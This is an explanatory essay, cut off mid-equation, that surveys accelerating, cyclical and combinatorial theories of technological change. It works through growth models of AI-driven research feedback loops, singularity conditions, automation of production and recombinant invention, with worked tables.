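# Accelerating, cyclical and combinatorial accounts of technological change, and what they imply for forecasts of transformative AI

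## Three accounts of technological change and what they say about AI

Scholars give three main accounts of the pace of technological change over the long run. In the accelerating account, change speeds itself up because each advance makes the next one easier or supports more people who can make it. In the cyclical account, change comes in waves that rise and fade over about half a century. In the combinatorial account, new technologies are combinations of old ones, so what people can invent depends on what they already have. All three took shape before AI systems could do much research of their own. Forecasters have since drawn on these accounts both to predict that AI will improve itself at runaway speed and to dismiss the idea.

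### Transformative AI and the intelligence explosion

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change in the economy and society comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016) defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The definition depends on effects, so a system could meet it without anything like a human mind. Karnofsky listed three ways to meet it: AI that does the whole job of human scientists in developing some world-changing technology; AI that can do, at about the cost of human labour, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages; and AI-based surveillance or weapons with consequences on that scale.

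AI that merely matched the impact of electrification or the computer would probably not count as transformative. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, plotted six measures of human empowerment and well-being over recorded history. The Industrial Revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did, and more than the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions that some writers identify. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement, as Karnofsky admitted, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) later distinguished several levels of transformation.

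The best-known argument that AI could become transformative abruptly comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good, a statistician, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The phrase now means a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems building better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) roughly defines "rapid" as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less.

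The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set the argument out as premises in *The Singularity*: human-level AI will arrive; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, AI as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Each step holds only if no war, deliberate halt or similar event intervenes. The argument also assumes that we can measure and compare intelligence across systems, which some critics deny.

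Good's reasoning bears mainly on the last step, where it is incomplete because machines can keep improving forever without improving much overall. If the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, and the next improvements are 5 percent, 2.5 percent, and so on, each machine is better than the one before, but the series levels off about 21 percent above its starting point. An explosion requires short rounds and gains that hold up from one round to the next.

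Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In a speed explosion, machines design faster chips, run on those chips, and so finish the next round of design sooner. They need not become more intelligent. Either explosion could happen without the other, but together they would reinforce each other.

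### Four shapes of growth

The size of the gains and how quickly they follow one another determine the shape of the curve. Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the curve would reach infinity at a finite date. An S-curve, also called a logistic or sigmoid curve, starts out nearly exponential, passes an inflection point and levels off under a ceiling.

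Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through Solomonoff's speed explosion as an example of the hyperbolic case. Suppose that chip speeds double in two years and that AI systems running on those chips then take over improving them. The AI systems run twice as fast on the new chips, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so in the model chip speeds double infinitely many times in that period.

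The table puts that curve beside the other three. All four start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Year | Linear: adds 0.5 a year | Exponential: doubles every 2 years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last | S-curve: ceiling of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.77 |
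| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8.00 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 4.00 | infinite | 3.75 |
| 8 | 5.00 | 16.0 | no value | 9.35 |
| 12 | 7.00 | 64.0 | no value | 13.9 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 1,024 | no value | 15.9 |

(With *t* for the year, the formulas are 1 + *t*/2, 2^(*t*/2), 4/(4 − *t*) and 16/(1 + 15 × (7/15)^(*t*/2)).)

For the first two years the curves are hard to tell apart. At year 1 all of them lie within about 6 percent of the exponential, less than the error in most historical data. The hyperbola, which later explodes, is the lowest of the four at that point. The exponential and the S-curve stay close for longer. They differ by about 2 percent at year 3 and 6 percent at year 4, although the exponential eventually reaches a thousand and the S-curve levels off at 16. The S-curve does not reach its inflection point until just after year 7. A good fit to early data is therefore weak evidence about what comes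 later, whether the forecast is an explosion or a plateau.

The infinite entry at year 4 is a finite-time singularity, the date at which a growth model gives an infinite value. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual interpretation is that the model stops applying before then, because a force too weak to notice at the start, such as overcrowding, grows along with the quantity and eventually dominates. A hyperbola can still describe an important period of history before that happens. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude higher, that period may last only a few years but include an enormous increase in capability.

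A shrinking doubling time does not guarantee a singularity. If the nth doubling took 2/n years (2 years, 1 year, two-thirds of a year, half a year and so on), the total time needed would grow without limit, so the curve would rise faster than any exponential but never reach infinity. Ord argues that forecasters have often confused this kind of growth with growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

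Linear growth also has empirical support. Total factor productivity measures how much output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, and growth theory normally assumes that it grows exponentially. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared exponential and linear growth across countries and periods and found strong evidence that productivity rises by constant amounts. Under linear growth, each doubling takes longer than the last. In the table, the linear curve takes two years to go from 1 to 2 and four more to go from 2 to 4.

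### The accounts and their usual forecasts

**Acceleration.** The economist Michael Kremer built a self-accelerating loop out of people. In the model that Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, sets out, a larger population contains more potential inventors, everyone can use what one of them invents, and better technology feeds a larger population. The population's growth rate then rises in proportion to its size, which is hyperbolic growth, and Kremer found roughly that pattern from prehistory until growth levelled off in recent decades. The inventor Ray Kurzweil applied the idea to technology as a whole. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that each generation of methods helps to create the next, so that the rate of progress doubles about every decade. The economist Robin Hanson saw jumps between steady rates where others saw a smooth speed-up.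 Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two million years of estimated world output with three exponential periods: hunting, with a doubling time of about 224,000 years, farming with 909, and industry with 6.3. (World output actually doubles about every 15 years; Hanson took the economy to be still in transition.)

Forecasters who use this account usually conclude that AI will bring the next speed-up, and that it will be steep. Kurzweil expected a century of progress, measured at the 2001 rate, within 25 years. He reaches that total if the first decade counts at twice the starting rate, the second at four times and half of the third at eight times (20 + 40 + 40 = 100). If the rate instead rises smoothly, with the same ten-year doubling, the total is about 67 years, so the forecast depends noticeably on how the increase is calculated. Growth in each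 of Hanson's periods was more than a hundred times faster than in the one before, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson named human-level machine intelligence as a possible cause of such a jump. Kremer wrote about human populations and made no forecast about AI. Others extend the loop by replacing human inventors with AI systems, since a company with enough chips can add AI researchers far faster than a population can add human ones.

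**Waves.** In the 1920s the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev reported that prices, interest rates and other series in the leading capitalist economies rose and fell together over about half a century. Economists now call such a proposed cycle, of about 40 to 60 years, a long wave or Kondratiev wave. Joseph Schumpeter attributed the waves to clusters of innovations, such as railways or electricity, which entrepreneurs exploit until the easy profits are gone. Carlota Perez later divided each technological revolution into a speculative build-out and, after a crash and reform, a period of broad use. Forecasters who reason this way tend to treat AI as the newest wave, or as a late stage of the computing wave. They expect a boom, probably a crash, and then decades in which firms and governments learn to use what was built during the boom. They accept that the change may be very large, but expect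 its size and pace to be similar to those of earlier waves.

The combinatorial account, developed by the economists Martin Weitzman and W. Brian Arthur and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, starts from the observation that inventors build new things out of existing parts. Ten technologies make 45 possible pairs, twenty make 190 and forty make 780, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the pairs, even without counting larger combinations. Most combinations are useless, however, and someone has to find out which. In Weitzman's model, this development work eventually limits growth, rather than the supply of combinations. Inventors are also limited at any time to what Kauffman calls "the adjacent possible", the things one step away from what already exists. What the account implies for AI depends on which part of invention is slow. AI that searches well could speed up invention in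 almost every field if searching through combinations is the slow part, but if building and testing are slow, better search would mostly add to the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

### How the accounts combine

These views conflict less than their followers sometimes suppose. Kurzweil's theory includes S-curves. A method such as shrinking transistors produces exponential gains until it reaches its limits, and then another method replaces it. Kurzweil counts the integrated circuit as the fifth such method in computing. A curve that rises steadily for a century may therefore consist of successive S-curves, each flattening as the next begins.

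The growth of the whole stack depends on when successor methods arrive and how far they raise the ceiling. Suppose each new method raises it tenfold. If successors arrive at equal intervals, the stack grows exponentially; if the intervals shrink, it grows faster than that; if no successor comes, it flattens. A sceptic who shows that the current method is nearing its ceiling has identified a real limit but hasn't yet shown that progress will stop. Enthusiasts who cite the century of unbroken progress still need to give a reason to expect the next method on time.

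Recombination can produce either smooth acceleration or waves. Invention speeds up smoothly as the number of possible combinations grows, provided that new parts arrive steadily and most of them fit together. But when many possible inventions need the same missing part, its arrival sets off a burst of invention that fades as inventors use up the good combinations, which looks like a wave from outside. Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2008), described the same opposing effects in whole economies, where growth slows as innovators exhaust the easy ideas but speeds up because a larger economy can explore more ideas.

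### Capability, technology and output

AI forecasters often conflate three questions: whether AI capability will explode, whether technology in general will, and whether economic output will. Evidence on one may do little to answer the others.

Good's argument is about capability, which is the hardest of the three to measure. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same record shows exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. No fact about chess determines which description is right. Many recent models avoid this problem by tracking how efficiently AI uses its chips, but Ord notes that, strictly, they model an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with intelligence held fixed. Definitions of an intelligence explosion also vary. Chan and colleagues require years of progress to happen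 within months, while *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) refers to exponential growth in capabilities, a definition that a fast but steady trend could meet. The same paper reports that AI researchers remain divided over whether an explosion will happen, and some of them may disagree because they define the term differently.

Better AI need not speed up technology in general, which includes medicine, materials, energy and everything else that people have to build and test. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, acknowledge that even AI that is superhuman in every domain might not accelerate technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators have to give approval. In their example, AI could shorten the design stage of a vaccine, but someone would still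 have to manufacture the doses and give them to people one at a time.

An invention raises output only when firms use it widely. Hanson observes that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down as the size of the whole begins to limit them. Only very rarely has a fast-growing part transformed the rest of the economy. But output could grow much faster without superhuman intelligence if companies could copy workers of ordinary human ability cheaply and in great numbers. Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages allows for this route to transformative AI.

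Discussions of explosive economic growth often use 30 percent a year as a benchmark, a rate at which the economy would double about every two years and eight months. Open Philanthropy lists the objections to expecting such growth: the rate is far outside anything on record, no part of the economy shows signs of it, and some work may be hard to automate. It answers that growth has sped up greatly over history, for reasons nobody fully understands, and that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another acceleration.

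## Growth models with feedback

Economists model a feedback loop with a few equations for how fast each quantity grows given the current size of the others, then solve them for the path over time. The same equations can produce growth that slows, holds steady or explodes, depending on one or two exponents.

### People, ideas and more people

Kremer's loop between people and ideas is the simplest case. Suppose each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and each idea improves everyone's technology by the same percentage. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the population. Suppose also that people live near subsistence, so that technology twice as good supports twice as many of them. The population L then grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

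growth rate of L = gL, or dL/dt = gL²

If population growth starts at 1 percent a year, the first doubling takes 50 years. By then growth has reached 2 percent, so the next doubling takes 25 years, and the population would become infinite in year 100.

This version of the loop makes two weak assumptions. The first is that better technology increases the population, which largely stopped happening once richer parents began having fewer children. The second is that ideas don't get harder to find as more are discovered.

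In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an idea production function, an equation giving the rate of new ideas from research effort and the existing stock of ideas, that drops the second assumption. In the notation that Ord uses, it reads:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ covers duplication, which economists call the "stepping-on-toes" effect. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is ½, they make it only 41 percent faster, because some of them do the same work or spend their time coordinating. The exponent β covers the "fishing-out" effect, in which researchers find the easy ideas first and the rest get harder. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

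growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

If β is 1, every doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given group of researchers can achieve, so technology would grow linearly with a research staff of fixed size. Kremer's assumption corresponds to β = 0 and λ = 1.

When β is positive, technology grows exponentially only if the top of the fraction grows as fast as the bottom, which happens when technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. If the workforce expands by 4 percent a year and λ/β is ½, technology improves by about 2 percent a year. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, if effort has been growing steadily. Economists call these models semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, but the growth lasts only as long as the workforce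 keeps expanding. The main reason to think β is above zero is that measured research productivity has fallen in many fields.

### Replacing the researchers with software

In Jones's model, nothing that researchers discover directly creates more researchers. AI could change that. Suppose AI systems can do all the work of AI research as well as people can, and let A now stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips yields. If C is the stock of chips, the research workforce is C × A, and substituting this for L gives:

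dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β), or growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If the number of chips is fixed, one doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ. It also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The next doubling therefore takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller. At the threshold, where λ = β (or r = 1), the doubling time stays constant and growth is exponential.

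(Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, where most of the literature uses it for the ratio λ/β. Both versions cross the threshold at 1, and they coincide when β is 1.)

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through a case above the threshold in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, which makes r about 1.39, and start from a growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. The singularity, where the curve reaches infinity, comes after 1/((λ − β) × starting growth rate) months. The starting rate is ln 2/4.5, or 0.154 a month, which gives 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.7 months. Because growth speeds up during the first doubling, that doubling takes only 3.9 months. If it instead takes the full 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 19.0 months.

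The table uses the 19-month version, in which each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. For comparison, it also shows a case exactly at the threshold and a case below it. In the case below the threshold, λ is lowered to 0.62, so r is 0.61 and each doubling takes 31 percent longer than the one before.

| Efficiency reached | r = 1.39: length of latest doubling (total) | r = 1: length (total) | r = 0.61: length (total) |
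|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 months (4.5) | 4.5 months (4.5) | 4.5 months (4.5) |
| 4 times | 3.4 (7.9) | 4.5 (9.0) | 5.9 (10.4) |
| 8 times | 2.6 (10.6) | 4.5 (13.5) | 7.7 (18.1) |
| 32 times | 1.5 (14.1) | 4.5 (22.5) | 13.3 (41.5) |
| 512 times | 0.5 (17.3) | 4.5 (40.5) | 39.1 (150.7) |
| Infinite | total of 19.0 | never | never |

Below the threshold, the loop still multiplies efficiency by 512, but it takes twelve and a half years rather than a year and a half. Growth never stops in this case either. Ord points out that diminishing returns in equations of this form can slow progress but can't halt it, and that a real ceiling requires an extra term.

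The explosive example requires λ to be above 1. In Ord's account of Jones's function, λ is at most 1, because doubling the researchers can hardly more than double the output if some of them duplicate each other's work. With β at 1.01 and λ capped at 1, r could not exceed 0.99, and growth would slow. The 19-month singularity therefore requires either that researchers gain more from each other's presence than they lose through duplication, or that λ captures something besides the number of researchers.

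Li and colleagues also ask what happens if a company diverts part of its AI workforce from capabilities research to other work, such as safety. Diverting a constant share only delays the singularity. A constant share of half, for example, would multiply the waiting time by 2^1.4, or about 2.6. To turn the explosion into exponential growth, the company would have to increase the diverted share as capability rises, to 47 percent at ten times the starting level and 85 percent at a thousand times.

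### When each round takes time

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately made the AI workforce more productive. They also make the rate of progress a fixed power of A, so any faster-than-exponential growth leads to a singularity in finite time. Ord relaxes both assumptions and finds that the singularity is much harder to reach than the equations imply.

The power A^r is mostly a convenience. Ord replaces it with a general function f(A) and finds the time A takes to reach infinity by integrating 1/f(A), which adds up the time needed for each small gain. If the integral is finite, there is a singularity. If f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, although efficiency grows faster than any exponential. It rises as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially. The growth rate goes up by the same amount with every doubling,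 so the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and these times shrink too slowly to have a finite sum.

Such an equation could arise if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that the range of functions between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that a modest amount of duplication or fishing-out would push the process out of that range.

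The range becomes much wider once each round of improvement takes time. Suppose every AI system takes six months to build its successor, and each round adds the square of the current level, A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over two and a half years, and passes ten trillion six months later. But A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. In the corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A² with time measured in rounds, A reaches infinity after six months, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

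Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation time, the time one round of the loop takes, to shrink fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. The gains per round must also not shrink so fast that their total stays below some limit. Even enormous gains can't compensate for rounds that shorten too slowly. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and gains that shrink as 1/n are enough to produce a singularity.

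Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, meets both conditions. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that such an explosion doesn't even require chip speeds to grow exponentially. If the nth generation of chips is n² times as fast as the original, the intervals still add up to a finite time, which they don't if it is only n times as fast. The weak point is the assumption that only design labour takes time. Chip makers also need new equipment and growing amounts of capital, and a factory can't produce a new generation arbitrarily fast, however quickly its designers think.

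Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. A successor to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print today's chips might take decades, better pretraining takes months, and an AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements if the rest stays the same. An explosion might then start as exponential growth at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens each generation, settle into a much faster exponential when generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

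Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which a discovery enlarges the AI workforce only after a fixed deployment delay. They prove that any such delay, however short, rules out a singularity at any value of r. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a tenfold gain would become a hundredfold gain after one doubling and a ten-thousandfold gain after two. The proof assumes that all the feedback is delayed, so it would not apply if some improvements took effect at once.

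Neither result is very reassuring. For people living through it, ten-thousandfold growth in a year would be much like growth to infinity. Ord notes that even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to the threshold itself. Jones's equation allows for duplicated research effort, but doubling the research workforce always speeds up progress by the same factor, however large the workforce already is. The equation therefore implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. Trammell's counterexample is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because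 they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them run tests in parallel, but someone has to develop the simulator first.

Trammell therefore adds a variable for the techniques that let researchers work in parallel, with progress limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or these techniques. If the techniques improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules one out. Trammell still thinks automated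 research will probably cause a technological explosion, partly because AI researchers could also become more intelligent and more varied in how they think. Hardly anyone has studied this question, but an experiment could help settle it by giving ever larger teams of AI agents the same research problem and recording when extra agents stop helping.

### How uncertain the date is, and how late the warning

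Even if r is above 1 and delays don't matter, the model's estimate of 16.7 months has no margin of error. Li and colleagues add one by letting improvements arrive at random, at an average rate that rises with capability. In their model, an explosion is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its date can vary widely, depending on whether progress consists of many small ideas or a few large ones.

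They also calculate how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. The observer sees every idea as it arrives, knows the initial rate of progress and the exact amount of acceleration to look for, and may be wrong at most 5 percent of the time. The table gives the results for r = 1.39 and the same initial growth rate as before.

| Size of each improvement | Average date of singularity (90% range), in months | Chance of singularity within a year | Average month in which the observer can tell | Average months then left |
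|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 (15.5–17.9) | almost none | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 percent | 17.0 (13.4–21.0) | 0.7% | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 (9.7–31.9) | 14% | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 (6.9–57.0) | 20% | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress comes in doublings, the observer needs nine of them. By then, efficiency has risen 512-fold and less than two months remain on average. Real observers know much less, and Li and colleagues suggest, without having proved it, that an observer who did not know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. But someone inside a laboratory might notice the change earlier, because they can see things the model leaves out, such as how much of the research AI is doing.

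The percentage uncertainty in forecasts doesn't shrink as the date approaches. In the doubling case, the expected time left is always about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with the same percentage spread. A government that needs twelve months to respond and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing in time would have to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The expected doubling time is initially 4.5 months, so even a government that started then would be too late to have that chance.

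Uncertainty about r makes the range of possible dates much wider. When Li and colleagues drew r from a distribution with 90 percent of its weight between 0.73 and 2.09, 74 percent of the draws were above 1. Within that group, the median wait for the singularity was 17 months, but 15 percent of cases took more than five years and 7 percent took more than ten. The average wait was infinite because values of r barely above 1 put the singularity so far off. They offer all these numbers as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts. Nobody knows the size of a typical improvement in AI research, in the sense the model requires, and the width of the distribution depends heavily on it.

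### Automating production

An explosion in research need not cause one in output. The production of goods has its own feedback loop, in which an economy invests part of its output in machines that produce more output. With a fixed number of workers, this loop weakens because each extra machine has fewer people to operate it and adds less output than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Eventually new investment only replaces machines that wear out, and output per worker grows only as fast as better technology allows.

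Automation weakens the brake. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which machines do a share α of the tasks in the economy and people do the rest:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

In the production function Y = AK^αL^(1−α), Y is output, A technology, K capital and L labour. If technology improves at a rate g, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), because some of the extra output is invested in more machines. With g at 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent when α is one-third, 3 percent when it is two-thirds and 10 percent when it is nine-tenths. At α = 1, labour drops out of the equation and Y = AK. Machines can then build more machines without more labour, so capital grows exponentially even if technology does not improve, and any improvement in technology raises the growth rate itself. World Commerce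 Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the condition for an explosion as increasing returns, meaning that every dollar the economy spends on running AI models must ultimately bring back more than a dollar of output.

Zeira's model fits the historical record poorly, however. Firms have been automating since the Industrial Revolution, so growth rates and capital's share of income should both have risen. In the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues explain this with a 1967 observation by the economist William Baumol. Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap, while services that improve slowly take up more of people's spending.

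The mathematics depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In Zeira's equation it is 1. When it is below 1, economists call the tasks weak links, and the scarcest one limits total output. For example, with two tasks and an elasticity of ½, output is 1/(1/x + 1/y), where x and y are the amounts of each task performed. With 2 units of each, output is 1. A tenfold increase in x raises output to 1.82, and an infinite amount of x raises it only to 2.

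Aghion and colleagues apply this to an economy in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the share left to people shrinks towards zero. Output still grows at a steady exponential rate. Automated goods become so cheap that capital's share of income settles at about one-third, and workers continue to earn about two-thirds from the shrinking share of tasks they perform. The same reasoning applies to research. Replacing L with C × A in Jones's function assumed that AI does all of the work. If some essential step still needs people, that step can prevent the explosion.

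In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. By this estimate, most of the gain came from giving more tasks to machines, which improve quickly, rather than from improving the machines on a fixed set of tasks. The estimate relies on a record of which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti compiled this record by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic".

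They then add a feedback loop in which more automation produces more ideas, and more ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth speeds up for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the entire economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060, because the last weak links must be eliminated first. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives choosing the problem as an example of a weak link, since a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

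The forecast depends heavily on whether the past is a fair guide to how quickly the last tasks will be automated. The model predicts slow growth partly because it is calibrated to decades in which engineers had to automate each task separately. A single AI system that could do most office work would remove many weak links at once, leaving physical tasks and tasks that people want other people to do. But weak links would still limit the gains from progress in any single field, however fast that field advances.

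### Sectors that speed one another up

The models above include only one kind of research or one economy-wide stock of ideas. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one makes research in the others more productive. For instance, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. This is one feedback loop, and the second is that higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas.

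A made-up example with two sectors shows why connections matter. Suppose r is 0.6 for both software research and chip research. Progress in either sector would slow down if the other stayed fixed. But the AI workforce is the product of software quality and chip quality, so it quadruples when both double. Research then speeds up by a factor of 2^(2λ), while ideas in each sector become harder to find by a factor of only 2^β. This lowers the threshold for an explosion from r = 1 to r = ½, which both sectors exceed. Measuring r below 1 in software alone therefore would not rule out an explosion in the wider network.

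In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation of other sectors produce a singularity within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough. They disagree with Jones and Tonetti less than the dates suggest, because both models can produce explosive growth and both depend on how soon machines take over the tasks that hold everything else back. Chip factories and laboratories take a long time to build, which slows the wider network relative to software alone and makes it harder to meet Ord's requirement that rounds keep getting shorter.

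### What theory alone can establish

Mathematics can show that some popular arguments don't work. A loop in which each AI system builds a better one need not lead to explosive growth, since r may be below 1. Explosive growth also remains possible even if ideas are getting harder to find, because β can be well above zero and still be smaller than λ. Theory also shows what would have to be measured, including r, generation times, the limits on parallel work and the tasks that remain for people. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

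Data from a limited range can't settle whether a process reaches a singularity, though, without an assumption about the form of the equation. The answer depends on the relation between progress and capability at every level, including levels nobody has reached. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. A forecaster using the standard equation would infer a hyperbola, but if the pattern continued, the measure would rise roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than exponential but finite at every date. Returns above the threshold are evidence for an explosion and returns below it are evidence against, but rough measurements near the threshold are weak evidence either way because a small error there can change whether the model predicts an explosion.

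Another problem is that some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. The average time between a system's mistakes, for example, becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on a particular set of tasks. Ord thinks the same could happen to time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Switching to a logarithmic scale, like the one for chess ratings, changes the shape of a curve but can't remove a singularity, since a number's logarithm goes to infinity when the number does.

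The equations also don't determine how far an explosion would go. Ord lists several limits that might stop it: the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, a lack of training data in some fields, or the limits of intelligence. Some of these could be far lower than others, and we can't tell from r which would be reached first.

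## Models of invention as recombination

An idea production function treats technology as a single number and doesn't explain why new ideas get easier or harder to find. Models of recombination try to explain this by counting what inventors could make from the parts they already have.

Ten components make 45 pairs, 120 sets of three and 210 sets of four. An inventor can use or leave out each component, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets in all, including the ten single components and the empty set. Every extra component doubles the total, so twenty components give about a million sets and forty about a trillion. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* that 266 components have about as many possible combinations as the observable universe has atoms.

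Combinations therefore soon become too numerous to limit invention. The models differ in what limits it instead, and their growth forecasts depend on that limit.

### Weitzman and the cost of development

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares invention to an agricultural station that crosses plant varieties to breed better ones. An inventor pairs two ideas, spends money developing the pair and, with luck, gets a new idea that can be paired with all the others. Weitzman's example was Edison, who tried thousands of materials as light bulb filaments. Once the bulb worked, it became a component of desk lamps and headlights.

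Clancy illustrates the process with 100 ideas, assuming that 1 percent of pairs are useful and that testing a pair costs $1 million. The table shows how the count changes, rounded down.

| Round | Ideas available | Pairs not yet tested | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion |
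| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion |

Through round 5, an economy the size of the United States could afford to test every idea, so only the supply of ideas limits progress, and progress accelerates. Testing every idea in round 6 would cost about seven times what the United States produced in 2020. From then on, the pace depends on how many tests the economy can pay for.

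The equations in Tsur and Zemel (2006), *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, show why the number of combinations eventually stops mattering. In slightly simplified notation, the model is:

new useful ideas per year = H × π(R/H)

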